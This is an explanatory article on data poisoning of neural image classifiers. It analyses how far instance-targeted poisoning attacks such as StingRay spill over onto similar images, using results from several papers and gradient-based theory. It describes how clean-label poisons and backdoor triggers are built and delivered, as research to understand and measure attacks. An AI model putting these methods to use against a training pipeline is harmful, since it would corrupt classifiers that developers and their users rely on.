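# Class-targeted and instance-targeted poisoning of neural image classifiers, and why the two are hard to separate

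## What poisoning does to an image classifier, and how its scope is described

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning system's training examples so that the trained system makes errors the attacker has chosen. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "otter" or "stop sign". In an instance-targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a single picture. In a class-targeted attack, the attacker wants it to mislabel most pictures of one class. The two can be hard to separate in practice. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) found that poison meant for one picture also changed the labels of similar pictures, and that even complete knowledge of the system did not make it easy to find the boundary between an effect on one picture and an effect on its class.

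### How a classifier learns

Developers train an image classifier on labeled images. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include airplanes, dogs and ships. ImageNet, the usual larger benchmark, has 1,000 classes. A deep neural network passes an image's pixel values through successive layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a probability for every class, and the classifier assigns the image the most probable one as its label.

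The parameters usually start out random. The training program shows the network a small batch of images and computes the loss, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the step as

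$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(X_B, Y_B, \theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, X_B and Y_B for the images and labels in the batch, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this thousands of times. All images share the same parameters, so a step that improves the fit to one image can also shift the output on others.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides the network into two parts. The feature extractor, φ, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the classification layer, f, turns that list into a label. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in feature space. Two photographs of the same kind of dog may differ in nearly every pixel and still lie close together in this space. The decision boundary separates the region where "dog" scores highest from the region where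 "cat" does, and an image's label depends on which side its point falls.

Some developers train the whole network from scratch, while others fine-tune a network that someone has already trained, adjusting it to their own images. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, φ stays fixed and f changes, so poison can move only the boundary. When the whole network learns from the poisoned data, the points move too, which makes the side effects of an attack harder to picture.

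### Changing the training set instead of the picture

The more familiar way to fool a classifier is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the network alone and alters the test image until it crosses the decision boundary. Evasion requires control of that image, whereas poisoning requires control of some training data and leaves the image unchanged. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a software maker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The software maker cannot edit the app but may be able to get files into the detector's training set. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a luggage scanner that works normally in every check before deployment and then passes one particular bag as safe.

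Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and later to a test image. The classifier then gives that image the adversarial label. According to the attack classification by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker does not, however, have to choose the test images in advance.

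The crudest way to poison a classifier is to add the target image to the training set under the wrong label. Someone checking the data would have a fair chance of noticing, and the attacker often can't choose the labels because the developer's staff assign them. Clean-label attacks work without control over labels, which is how NIST defines them. Cinà and colleagues stress that the changes to the images are too slight to alter what the images show. Both descriptions usually apply, because a picture of a dog will be labeled "dog" only if it still looks like one to the labeler.

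The poison budget is the number of training images the attacker may add or alter. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) expresses it as a fraction ε of the clean training set, so a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 images. Budgets from different papers are not always comparable. Jagielski and colleagues count poisons relative to the size of the group under attack. If a group has 100 training images, a poisoning rate of 1 means 100 poisons, or 0.2% of a training set of 50,000.

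Researchers also have to decide what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the network's design and the training settings. Cinà and colleagues include the trained parameters and the random starting values in what an attacker may know about the model. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the network's design but not its starting values or the random order in which the victim's program will process the images. An attacker who lacks such information can train a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the victim's network, and use it to design the poisons. White-box experiments mostly test the worst case. They matter to the question of scope because they show what remains hard to predict even when the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

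### One formula, four choices of target

Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. With an average in place of their sum, which makes no difference to the solution for a given set of targets, it reads

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \ell\big(F_{\theta(\Delta)}(x),\, y^{adv}_x\big), \quad \text{where } \theta(\Delta) \text{ minimises } \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_j+\Delta_j),\, y_j\big).$$

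The right-hand part is ordinary training: the victim looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on N training images, some of which the attacker has changed by adding Δ. The set C contains the changes the attacker may make, so it defines both the poison budget and how visible each change can be. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the Δ that gives the trained network F the lowest average loss on a set of test images T, measured against the adversarial label y^adv for each image. Evaluating a candidate Δ exactly would require training the network again from scratch, so practical attacks rely on approximations.

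T alone determines the attack's intended scope. The attack is instance-targeted if T holds one photograph, and class-targeted if T holds all the dogs. If T holds only the green cars, or one breed of dog, the attack targets a subpopulation. If T is the whole test set, the attack aims to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues similarly describe scope with a filter function that returns 1 for images the attacker wants to hit and 0 for the rest. The attack is instance-targeted when the filter selects a single point, and is what security researchers call an availability attack when it selects every point.

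An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy often does not care which wrong labels y^adv it gives, so Lu and colleagues maximise the loss on the correct labels instead of minimising it on chosen wrong ones. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, consider two class-level aims. The first is to make the classifier assign every image to a single "supplanter" class, and the second is to reduce accuracy on one "victim" class while preserving it on the rest.

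The size of T also affects how the attacker designs the poison. An attacker with one target image has that image while designing the poison. An attacker targeting all dogs can't have every target image, because some of the photographs the classifier will process after deployment haven't been taken yet. The attacker must therefore work from a sample and hope that the effect carries over. Jagielski and colleagues model this by giving the attacker a separate auxiliary dataset and measuring the damage on test images that weren't used in the design. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two cases by whether the attacker targets a known set of points or a distribution.

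A recent survey, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sorts attacks by scope into four categories:

- Single-instance attacks aim at one specific test sample and leave overall performance alone.
- Single-pattern attacks aim at a group of inputs that share a pattern. Backdoors are the main example, and T is then the set of images that carry the trigger.
- Single-class attacks aim at all instances of one class while other classes keep their accuracy.
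- Broad-scope attacks aim at several classes or at the entire dataset.

The survey's categories do not exactly match the four choices of T above. It has no separate category for subpopulations, and it mentions the attack of Jagielski and colleagues elsewhere, as a kind of targeted attack.

### Intended and realised scope

The survey presents its categories as a ranking by breadth of impact, but it sorts attacks by what their designers intended. It lists StingRay, the attack of Suciu and colleagues, under single-instance attacks, although its effect on images extended beyond single instances. The word "scope" has two meanings here. The intended scope, T, is the set of images the attacker means to affect. The realised scope is the set of images whose labels change when the poisoned classifier replaces the clean one.

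The formula does not tie intended scope to realised scope. It contains no term for images outside T, so two poisons that do equally well on a single target photograph could have completely different effects on similar photographs. Cinà and colleagues write that attacks designed for specific test instances are not expected to generalise to others, even others of the same class. That is a reasonable guess, but realised scope can only be established by measurement. Suciu and colleagues warn that other images from the target's true class may also be misclassified unless the poison reshapes the boundary around the target alone. Realised scope can also be narrower than intended, as when an attack on all dogs changes the predicted labels of only a third of them.

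An attacker can try to limit the effect on other images by adding a second term to the objective. In one version, described by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker minimises the loss on the targets together with the ordinary loss on a set of clean images. Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, the rise in error rate on images inside the filter, separately from collateral damage, the rise on images outside it. In a single-image attack, nearly the whole test set lies outside the filter, so a few dozen newly misclassified neighbours barely raise the collateral damage.

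Realised scope is also hard to establish because two networks trained on the same clean data from different random starting points will disagree about some test images. A change in an image's predicted label is therefore evidence of poisoning only if it occurs more often than it would between clean runs.

### What the usual measures can miss

Papers on single-image attacks typically report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target image receives the adversarial label. This rate depends only on the targets, so an attack that makes the classifier mislabel just the targeted dog image scores the same as one that makes it mislabel every dog image.

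Suciu and colleagues introduced the performance drop ratio (PDR) to measure poisoning's side effects. It is the poisoned classifier's performance divided by the clean one's. For their image classifier, performance means average accuracy. If the clean classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and the poisoned one labels 8,820 correctly, the PDR is 0.98. The PDR would be the same whether the net loss of 180 correct answers was spread evenly, with 18 in each of ten classes, or fell entirely on the 1,000 dog images.

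Per-class accuracy, the share of a class's test images that receive the right label, distinguishes those cases. Zhao and Lao observed that earlier work on lowering accuracy had mostly ignored errors in individual classes, so they proposed two measures. The change-from-target rate is how much of a class the classifier gets wrong because of the poisoning, and the change-to-target rate is how many images move into the supplanter class.

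It is useful to look at classes separately because one class's failure can have only a limited effect on overall accuracy. With K classes of equal size, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a class whose accuracy falls from a_k to zero lowers the average by a_k/K, which is at most 1/K. The table gives the largest possible losses for CIFAR-10's test set, which has 1,000 images per class, and ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, which has 50 per class.

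| What the classifier loses | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.01 point | 0.002 point |
| A tenth of one class | 1 point | 0.01 point |
| One entire class | 10 points | 0.1 point |

Wiping out one class lowers overall accuracy noticeably on CIFAR-10, but by only a tenth of a percentage point on ImageNet, a change that random initialization could easily cause. The PDR has the same problem. If all classes start with the same accuracy, wiping one out gives a PDR of 0.9 with ten classes and 0.999 with a thousand. A reader who saw only the second figure might well conclude that the attack had a very narrow effect.

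Average accuracy can hide this sort of damage even when there is no attacker. Data augmentation, which means cropping and otherwise varying the training images, generally makes classifiers more accurate. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that strong augmentation can still reduce accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20% compared with milder settings, and it plots the 50 worst-hit classes separately from the other 950 to show the loss. Even if all 50 lost 20 points, the overall average would fall by only one point, and modest gains in the remaining classes would cancel that.

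Per-class accuracy can also hide damage to a small group within a class. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 1,000 dogs, 50 of them from one breed. If poisoning makes the classifier mislabel all 50, accuracy on dogs falls by at most 5 points and overall accuracy by at most half a point. Finding out whether an attack on one photograph also affected others requires checking the classifier's output on the images most similar to it.

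## The 2018 experiment that found the boundary hard to locate

The finding that narrow and broad poisoning are hard to tell apart comes from one experiment on one small classifier, in a paper mainly about attackers' knowledge and control. Suciu and colleagues thought that security researchers often overestimated both, and they wanted to measure how much difference this made. They built a poisoning attack, StingRay, and tested it with a fully informed attacker and several weaker ones.

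### What the attacker knows and wants

Their description of an attacker has four parts, whose initials spell FAIL. Features are the parts of each example the attacker can see, which in an image are pixels. Algorithm is what the attacker knows about the network's design and training. Instances are the training examples the attacker has. Leverage is how much of each example the attacker can alter. The strongest attacker sees every pixel, knows the network and the training method, has all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and can alter any part of an image. Each weaker attacker is more limited in one of these four ways.

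The attacker wants the classifier to give one target the adversarial label while performing about as well overall as it did before. StingRay is therefore instance-targeted by design, and it is also a clean-label attack. Two diagrams in the slides for the researchers' conference talk illustrate the goal of preserving performance. In the first, a poisoned decision boundary encloses the target and its neighbours. In the next, StingRay's boundary bends around the target alone.

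### From a target image to a poisoned network

The classifier had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by a larger layer that combines them. Before any attack, it labeled 78% of held-out images correctly, and many of those probably lay close to a decision boundary.

Suciu and colleagues picked 100 target images, spread evenly over the ten classes. For each image, the attacker aimed for the classifier's second-best guess. If the network rated a picture most likely a dog and next most likely a cat, the attacker tried to get it classified as a cat. The second-best guess is usually the easiest wrong label to obtain, so the success rates below are little guide to how often an attacker would succeed with a particular label, such as "ship" for a dog.

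The attacker then looks for base images, which are training images that already have the adversarial label and lie close to the target in feature space. In the example, these are cat pictures that the network represents in much the same way as the target dog. Suciu and colleagues measured closeness at the third hidden layer, a choice they explain as a compromise in a longer technical report. At a deeper layer, smaller pixel changes may be enough, but the poisons may work less well on networks other than the one used to design them.

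Next, the attacker alters each base image so that its third-layer numbers move towards the target's. Suciu and colleagues adapted JSMA, an evasion method that repeatedly picks the pair of pixels that, when altered, do most to make the network choose a given class. They explained in the talk that they changed its objective to push the image towards one particular target instead. The altered cat still has to look like a cat to whoever labels it, so they limited the changes to 3.5% of the image, or about 110 pixels by their count. They were probably counting colour values, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of those and only 1,024 pixels.

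In the last step, the attack on the image classifier continues training the already trained network on batches of 32 images that mix poisons with clean pictures. All the layers can change. Suciu and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 32 poisons per batch and kept the proportion with the highest success rate. They stopped when the network gave the target a different label or when they had used 64 poisons.

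Delivering the poisons this way gives them an unusually strong effect. Sixty-four images are only 0.13% of the training set, but at 32 per batch they fill two whole batches, and the network learns from them after its ordinary training ends. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) object that an attacker may not realistically be able to fill 12.5% to 100% of every batch. Two of the StingRay researchers, Suciu and Tudor Dumitraș, co-wrote that paper.

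Success rates for this kind of attack depend heavily on how the victim trains. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, compared several attacks under common conditions, including feature collision, which also moves poisons close to the target in feature space. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time if the victim adapted an already trained network, but only about 1% on average if the victim trained from scratch. StingRay's success rate therefore applies to a network that gets concentrated poison late in training, and it could be much lower under other training conditions.

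### What happened to the targets

In the experiment by Suciu and colleagues, the attacker with full knowledge changed the target's label in 70% of attempts, with a PDR of 0.97. They report three success rates for each attacker. Perceived success is the rate on the attacker's own copy of the classifier. Actual success is the rate on the victim's classifier when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the copy. Potential success is the rate on the victim's classifier if the attacker launched every attack. The table gives the results for the fully informed attacker and four of the weaker ones.

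| Attacker's limitation | Perceived | Actual | Potential | Actual PDR | Poisons (mean / median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 70% | 74% | 0.97 | 18 / 16 |
| Sees only the central 39% of each image | 87% | 63% | 67% | 0.96 | 8 / 4 |
| Sees only the central 66% of each image | 84% | 71% | 74% | 0.95 | 8 / 4 |
| Designs poisons on a network with one layer fewer | 83% | 65% | 68% | 0.97 | 17 / 14 |
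| Has 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73% | 68% | 76% | 0.96 | 17 / 16 |

The first row has three different success rates because even a fully informed attacker's copy did not behave exactly like the victim's classifier. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to known randomness in the software they used. The order in which it processed the images varied from run to run, so the two networks ended up with slightly different parameters. "Full knowledge" therefore meant knowing everything about the training procedure except how a particular run would turn out.

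If all three rates are shares of the same 100 targets, the attacker's forecast was wrong for 12 of them. Seventy-eight attacks worked on the copy, and 70 of those also worked on the victim, so eight failed unexpectedly. Another four failed on the copy but would have worked on the victim. These errors concern only the image each attack was designed around. Suciu and colleagues do not report how well the copy predicted which other images would be classified differently.

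Suciu and colleagues say in their text and summary table that the attack needed an average of 16 poisons. Their detailed results for successful attacks give a mean of 18, a median of 16 and a standard deviation of 15. The "average" of 16 is therefore probably the median, although the average they report for their malware experiment, 77, matches the mean. The large standard deviation is more informative than either figure because it shows that some targets needed far more poisons than others.

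Attackers who could alter only part of each image did slightly better than those who could alter all of it. In three versions of this test, actual success was 70%, 71% and 78%. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller overall changes made the poisons as a group less conspicuous, and in the talk they credited a "constrained localized strategy". The actual PDR stayed at 0.97 in all three versions, so it gives no sign that restricting the changes made the attack narrower. The gain may also be partly luck, because rerunning the training changed the outcome for 12 targets.

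It isn't even clear which restriction helped most. In the results table, the labels 25%, 50% and 75% refer to the share of pixels the attacker could not alter, but in one version of the technical report they refer to the share the attacker could alter. The most successful attacker therefore controlled either a quarter or three quarters of each image.

### Where the lost accuracy went

A PDR of 0.97 means that the poisoned classifier kept 97% of its original accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 78% to about 75.7%. Suciu and colleagues concluded that the loss came from other test images, similar to the target, which the classifier now gave the adversarial label. In the running example, the attack that made the classifier label one dog as a cat also made it mislabel similar pictures as cats.

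The paper does not report how many images changed, how similarity was judged or which classes the images belonged to. On 10,000 test images, a loss of 2.3 points is about 234 correct answers. If all of them came from the target's class, which has 1,000 test images, that class would lose about 23 points of accuracy and might fall from 78% to 55%. This is only an illustration, because the paper has no breakdown by class. The diagnosis suggests that the damage was concentrated, but similar images need not all belong to one class. A brown horse on grass may look more like the target dog than a white poodle on a sofa does.

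The number of images that changed label could also be well above 234, because PDR measures the net change in correct answers. When poison enlarges the region that the network labels "cat", the network will correctly label some cats it used to mistake for dogs, which offsets some of the losses. An image that goes from one wrong label to another does not affect PDR.

Some of the loss may have been unrelated to similarity to the target. Suciu and colleagues updated a trained network with a few unusual batches, and extra training can change a network's predictions even when the images are clean. They do not report a control run that gave the same network the same number of ordinary batches. With that control, they could have measured how many predicted labels change without poison, and whether the images whose labels changed under poison were closer to the target than those whose labels changed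 anyway.

StingRay checks for side effects. Before launching an attack, the attacker estimates the PDR on their own copy and gives up if it is too low. In an early version of the technical report, the attacker aims for a PDR of at least 0.95. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, that allows a loss of 3.9 percentage points, or 390 correct answers. If they all came from one class, that class's accuracy would fall by half and the attack would still pass. The check limits the total damage but not how much of it falls on one class, so an attack that passes could be class-targeted in effect.

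Suciu and colleagues found that the PDR on the attacker's copy was generally close to the PDR on the victim's classifier, which made the overall damage easy to estimate. They also wrote that the boundary between a narrow attack and a broad one was hard to find. Both can be true because an attacker may know roughly how many more images the classifier will get wrong without knowing which ones.

### How an attacker might narrow the effect

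Suciu and colleagues thought that an attacker could reduce the side effects by making the poisons more specific to the target, though the attack would then need more of them. They suggested adjusting the layer at which the attacker compares images and the amount by which each poison may differ from its base image. They did not test this or say which layer or limit would give the narrowest effect. Later researchers have varied some of these settings.

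The technical report's explanation of StingRay suggests why a narrower attack might need more poisons. Each poison copies only some of the target's features and has a weak effect by itself. Because different poisons copy different features, together they teach the classifier to associate the whole combination with the adversarial label. An image that has only a few of those features should then be less affected, but the 2018 experiment did not test this.

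The median successful attack used 16 of the 64 available poisons, because the program stopped as soon as the target changed label. Suciu and colleagues chose the number of poisons per batch to maximise success, not to protect other images. Their 2.3-point loss is therefore a side effect of an attack tuned mainly to hit its target, and it does not show how narrow a careful attacker could make the attack.

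In the table above, the attackers who saw only the central part of each image used eight poisons on average, less than half the usual number, and did slightly more damage, with PDRs of 0.95 and 0.96. This hints that a more precise attack needs more poisons. The evidence is weak, however, because these attackers also knew less about the images, and that alone might have made their poisons less precise.

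Suciu and colleagues also warn that the attack may become indiscriminate if the learning rate is high and a batch contains too many poisons. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a batch determines the step's direction by averaging over its images. If 4 images in a batch of 32 are poisons, the other 28 still push the network to keep its existing labels. If all 32 are poisons, no clean images counteract them, and a large step can affect how the network classifies images that have little in common with the target. With too few poisons, the target keeps its correct label. An attacker who wants to change the label of only one image has to find settings between these two failures, and Suciu and colleagues don't measure how wide that range is.

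### What the "fine-grained boundary" means

Suciu and colleagues concluded from the mislabeled neighbours that in neural networks a "fine-grained boundary" divides attacks on a single image, which change only the target's classification, from attacks on a class, which also change the classification of much of the target's class. They added that finding this boundary, which is distinct from the decision boundary between dogs and cats, is "not straightforward", even for an attacker with complete knowledge.

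"Fine-grained" suggests that a small adjustment to the poisons could move an attack from one side of the boundary to the other. Showing this would have required varying the settings in small steps and recording which images changed each time. The experiment measured overall accuracy and examined why it dropped, but did not record the full set of images that any attack affected. It supports the more modest conclusion that an attack designed for one image, by a fully informed attacker trying to limit side effects, still affected similar images.

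"Not straightforward" is also a weaker claim than "impossible". A fully informed attacker can train a copy of the classifier, run every available test image through it and list the ones whose labels have changed. If the list is too long, the attacker can adjust the poisons and try again. This takes a lot of computing and leaves out images the attacker doesn't have. The victim's training may also produce a classifier that behaves differently from the copy. Suciu and colleagues do not separate these difficulties, so their remark could mean that narrow poisons are hard to design, that their effects are hard to predict, or both.

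The remark is about neural networks in general, but the evidence comes from one small network and one dataset. The paper's three other test systems were not neural networks, and they lost less performance. PDR was 0.99 for an Android malware detector, 1.00 for a program that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, and 0.98 for one that predicts data breaches. But StingRay also succeeded less often on those systems, at 50%, 6% and 34%, and Suciu and colleagues measured their performance with a score other than accuracy because the data were unbalanced. In the malware test, they also retrained the detector from scratch instead of updating one that was already trained. Any of these differences could explain the higher PDRs, so the results don't show that neural networks are unusually prone to collateral damage.

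In the technical report, Suciu and colleagues offer a different interpretation of their results. Neural networks can memorise training images with random labels, and StingRay might force a network to memorise the wrong answer for one target while still handling other images normally. They describe their results as consistent with this hypothesis and leave testing it to future work. The mislabelled neighbours count against a strict version of the hypothesis, since memorising only the target would not have changed how the network classified images that merely resembled it.

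## Theory: how one training image changes the predictions on others

In a single training step on a poisoned image, the effect on another image depends on how far the two images' scores respond to the same parameters in the same direction. Poison aimed at one image can therefore also affect others that are similar to it in this sense.

### One training step on one poison

Take a classifier that separates dogs from cats. Let s(x, θ) be the margin of image x, meaning its score for "dog" minus its score for "cat" when the network has parameters θ. The label is "dog" if the margin is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The attacker wants to push a target dog's margin below zero using a poison x_p that carries the label "cat". When the training program processes the poison, it changes the parameters to

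$$\theta_{new} = \theta - \eta\, g_p\, \nabla_\theta s(x_p, \theta).$$

As before, η is the step size. The gradient ∇_θ s(x_p, θ) lists the rate at which the poison's margin changes with each parameter, and g_p is the rate at which the loss on the poison changes with its margin. Here g_p is positive, because a higher margin makes the label "cat" less probable.

Now take any other image x′. If the step is small, each parameter's contribution to the change in x′'s margin is roughly the change in that parameter times the sensitivity of x′ to it. Adding these up gives

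$$s(x', \theta_{new}) - s(x', \theta) \approx -\,\eta\, g_p\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta s(x', \theta),\ \nabla_\theta s(x_p, \theta) \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. If the inner product is positive, the step moves the prediction on x′ towards "cat" along with the poison's, and if it is negative, the network becomes more confident that x′ is a dog. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) gives this derivation for a general network.

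The formula applies to the target and its neighbours alike, so an attack on one image has a narrow effect only if the poison's gradient overlaps strongly with the target's gradient and weakly with those of other images. The attack in *Witches' Brew* seeks the overlap with the target by designing poisons whose gradients line up with the gradient that would train the model to mislabel it.

An ordinary cat photograph makes a poor poison because its g_p is small. With the usual loss function, g_p is close to 0 when the network already assigns the poison a high probability of being a cat, and close to 1 when it assigns a high probability to dog. An attacker who moves a cat picture towards the target in feature space increases both g_p and the inner product. As the network learns to label the poison "cat", g_p shrinks and the poison's influence declines.

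The formula becomes simpler when the developer retrains only the last layer. The margin is then s(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the image's fixed list of features and w is the list of weights the program can change. The gradient with respect to w is φ(x) itself, so the change in margin is

$$-\,\eta\, g_p\, \varphi(x') \cdot \varphi(x_p).$$

This is exact for a single step because the margin is linear in w. A poison's effect on another image then depends only on the inner product of their features.

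### A worked example

Suppose that φ gives each image two features. The target is a dog with features (1, b), and the other dogs all have features (1, 0). All the dogs share the first feature, and b measures how much the target differs from the other dogs. The weights start at w = (1, 0), so every dog has a margin of 1. The attacker wants to lower the target's margin by 1.2, to −0.2.

Let c be the total weight of the poisoning, which is the sum of η g_p over all steps on poisons. A poison with features φ(x_p) lowers the margin of x′ by c φ(x_p) · φ(x′). If the poison copies the target's features exactly, the target's margin falls by c(1 + b²) and a classmate's by c. The table shows the c needed to lower the target's margin by 1.2 with this poison and with more selective ones.

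| Target's own feature b | Poison's features | Total weight c | Fall in classmates' margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 2), a copy of the target | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0, 2), only the target's own feature | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5), a copy of the target | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5), a partial copy | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5), only the target's own feature | 4.80 | 0 |

When b is 2, the target is an unusual dog. Copying it lowers its classmates' margin from 1 to 0.76, so they keep their label. When b is 0.5, the target is a fairly typical dog, and copying it lowers their margin to 0.04. Real classmates do not all start at 1, and any that start below 0.96 would be classified as cats. StingRay's test classifier probably had many such images.

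The attacker can avoid affecting the classmates by leaving out the shared feature, but the total weight then rises by a factor of (1 + b²)/b². This factor is 1.25 for the unusual dog and 5 for the typical one, and it would be 101 for a target with b = 0.1. If every poison contributes the same weight, the attacker needs five times as many poisons to target the typical dog alone. This agrees with the untested suggestion by Suciu and colleagues that a narrower attack needs more poisons.

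The exact factor depends on how strongly a poison can show the target's own feature. If the attacker could exaggerate that feature until the poison's feature vector had the same Euclidean length as the target's, the factor for the typical dog would fall from 5 to about 2.2. But a clean-label poison must look like a cat, and there may be no small pixel change that adds the target's own feature to a cat picture without adding some general resemblance to dogs.

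### How the clean images resist

The example leaves out the rest of the training set. Clean dogs in later batches push the first weight back up, which restores the classmates. They restore the target too, unless the poison has changed the second weight enough to keep it mislabeled. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool from statistics to bear on this. An influence function estimates how the fully trained model would change if one training image z counted slightly more. Its effect on the loss at a test image x′ is

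$$\mathcal{I}(z, x') = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x', \theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta).$$

This again multiplies two gradients, but with the inverse of H between them. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It is large in directions where changing the parameters would quickly raise the loss on many training images, so its inverse reduces the effect of a poison in those directions. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

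In the worked example, suppose the training loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first weight than along the second, because so many dogs depend on the first. The copied poison then affects a classmate in proportion to 1/100 and the target in proportion to 1/100 + b². With b = 0.5, moving the target by 1.2 moves the classmates by about 0.05 instead of 0.96. The poison must also be weighted almost five times as heavily, since most of its push is along the first weight, where the clean images cancel it.

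The same poison can therefore have a broad effect after a few training steps and a narrow one after training has converged. StingRay introduces its poison briefly and late in training, which is closer to the few-step case and may partly explain why predictions on similar images changed along with the prediction on the target.

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to design poisons. They took an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The network labeled 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then attacked each of the 591 separately, changing training images so slightly that they stayed identical when stored with 8 bits per colour value. Altering one training image flipped the predicted label for 57% of the targets, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

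The attack changed the pixels by less than 1% of a training image's average distance to the centre of its class, but in feature space the change was about as large as that average distance. Koh and Liang observed that the attack pushed the altered image in a direction in which the training images vary little. Few clean images constrain the network in that direction, so it overfits to the poison. In the worked example, this corresponds to using the target's own feature. Koh and Liang do not report how many other test images changed label in each attack, so the high success rates don't show that the effects were narrow.

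In another test they targeted a subpopulation, 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and settings. They designed the poison to raise the average loss over all 30, and altering a single training image flipped the predictions on 16. That image contained both a dog and a fish, and the network was less sure of it than of any other training image. Such images have a high loss and therefore a large g_p. The result shows that one poison can change the predictions on many images in a group when designed to, at least with fixed features and a training set of 1,800.

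### Measuring the spread in real networks

He and Su call a classifier "locally elastic" if a training step on one image changes its predictions on similar images much more than on dissimilar ones. They measured the change in the prediction at another input x′ as a fraction of the change at the input used for the step. On two sets of artificial points, this fraction fell steadily with distance along the surface containing the points, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. For networks of the same size without the nonlinear function between layers, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14.

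A network with one hidden layer and random starting weights illustrates the difference. Without the nonlinearity, how much a training step on image x changes the prediction on image x′ depends on the inner product of the raw inputs. With the nonlinearity, that product is multiplied by the share of the neurons active for x that are also active for x′. If the two images activate different neurons, their predictions depend on different parameters, so a step on one has little effect on the other.

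He and Su also tested ResNet-152, a large network trained on ImageNet. They took a training step on each of 50 tabby cat images and found that predictions changed significantly more on tiger cats than on warplanes. In one example, the change was 15 times larger for the tiger cat, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in raw pixels. The evidence from photographs is weaker than the evidence from artificial points. One average reported for the ImageNet test seems to show the opposite effect. When they used the spread to sort images from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes without labels, they were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

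In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) studied how the effect of one training image on another depends on their classes. They computed the gradient of the loss on pairs of correctly labeled images and called a pair "stiff" if the two gradients pointed in similar directions, so that a step on one image also lowered the loss on the other. In a two-class problem, changing an image's label from "dog" to "cat" reverses the direction of its gradient. If two dog images are stiff, mislabeling one as a cat therefore means that a step on it raises the loss on the other, so poison can spread through a class with high stiffness.

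They found high stiffness within classes for most of training, in several kinds of network and on four image collections. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes sorted into 20 groups, such as related animals, stiffness was highest within a class. It was lower between different classes in the same group, but still above the average for all pairs from different classes, even though the network had received no information about the groups. By this measure, poison may also affect predictions on images outside the target's class.

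Once the network began to overfit, meaning that its loss kept falling on training images but rose on new ones, stiffness drifted towards zero even within a class. Fort and colleagues also estimated the distance at which two images of the same class stop affecting each other, and found that it shrank during training. This suggests that poison introduced late in training would affect other images less than poison introduced early. But stiffness is averaged over pairs, so even when it is zero, a training step on one image may still push some images of the same class towards the wrong label and others towards the right one.

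Networks trained with a higher learning rate also had smaller stiff regions. This does not contradict the warning by Suciu and colleagues about high learning rates, which concerned the size of the steps taken on the poison itself. Fort and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates and then examined the effect of a tiny step.

### Why rare images can move alone

Most classes contain a few common kinds of picture and many rare ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modelled a class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles, including a "long tail" that each contribute very few images. He defined the memorisation of a training image as the probability that the classifier labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the same probability when that image is left out of training. A high value means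 that the other images are not enough to predict its label.

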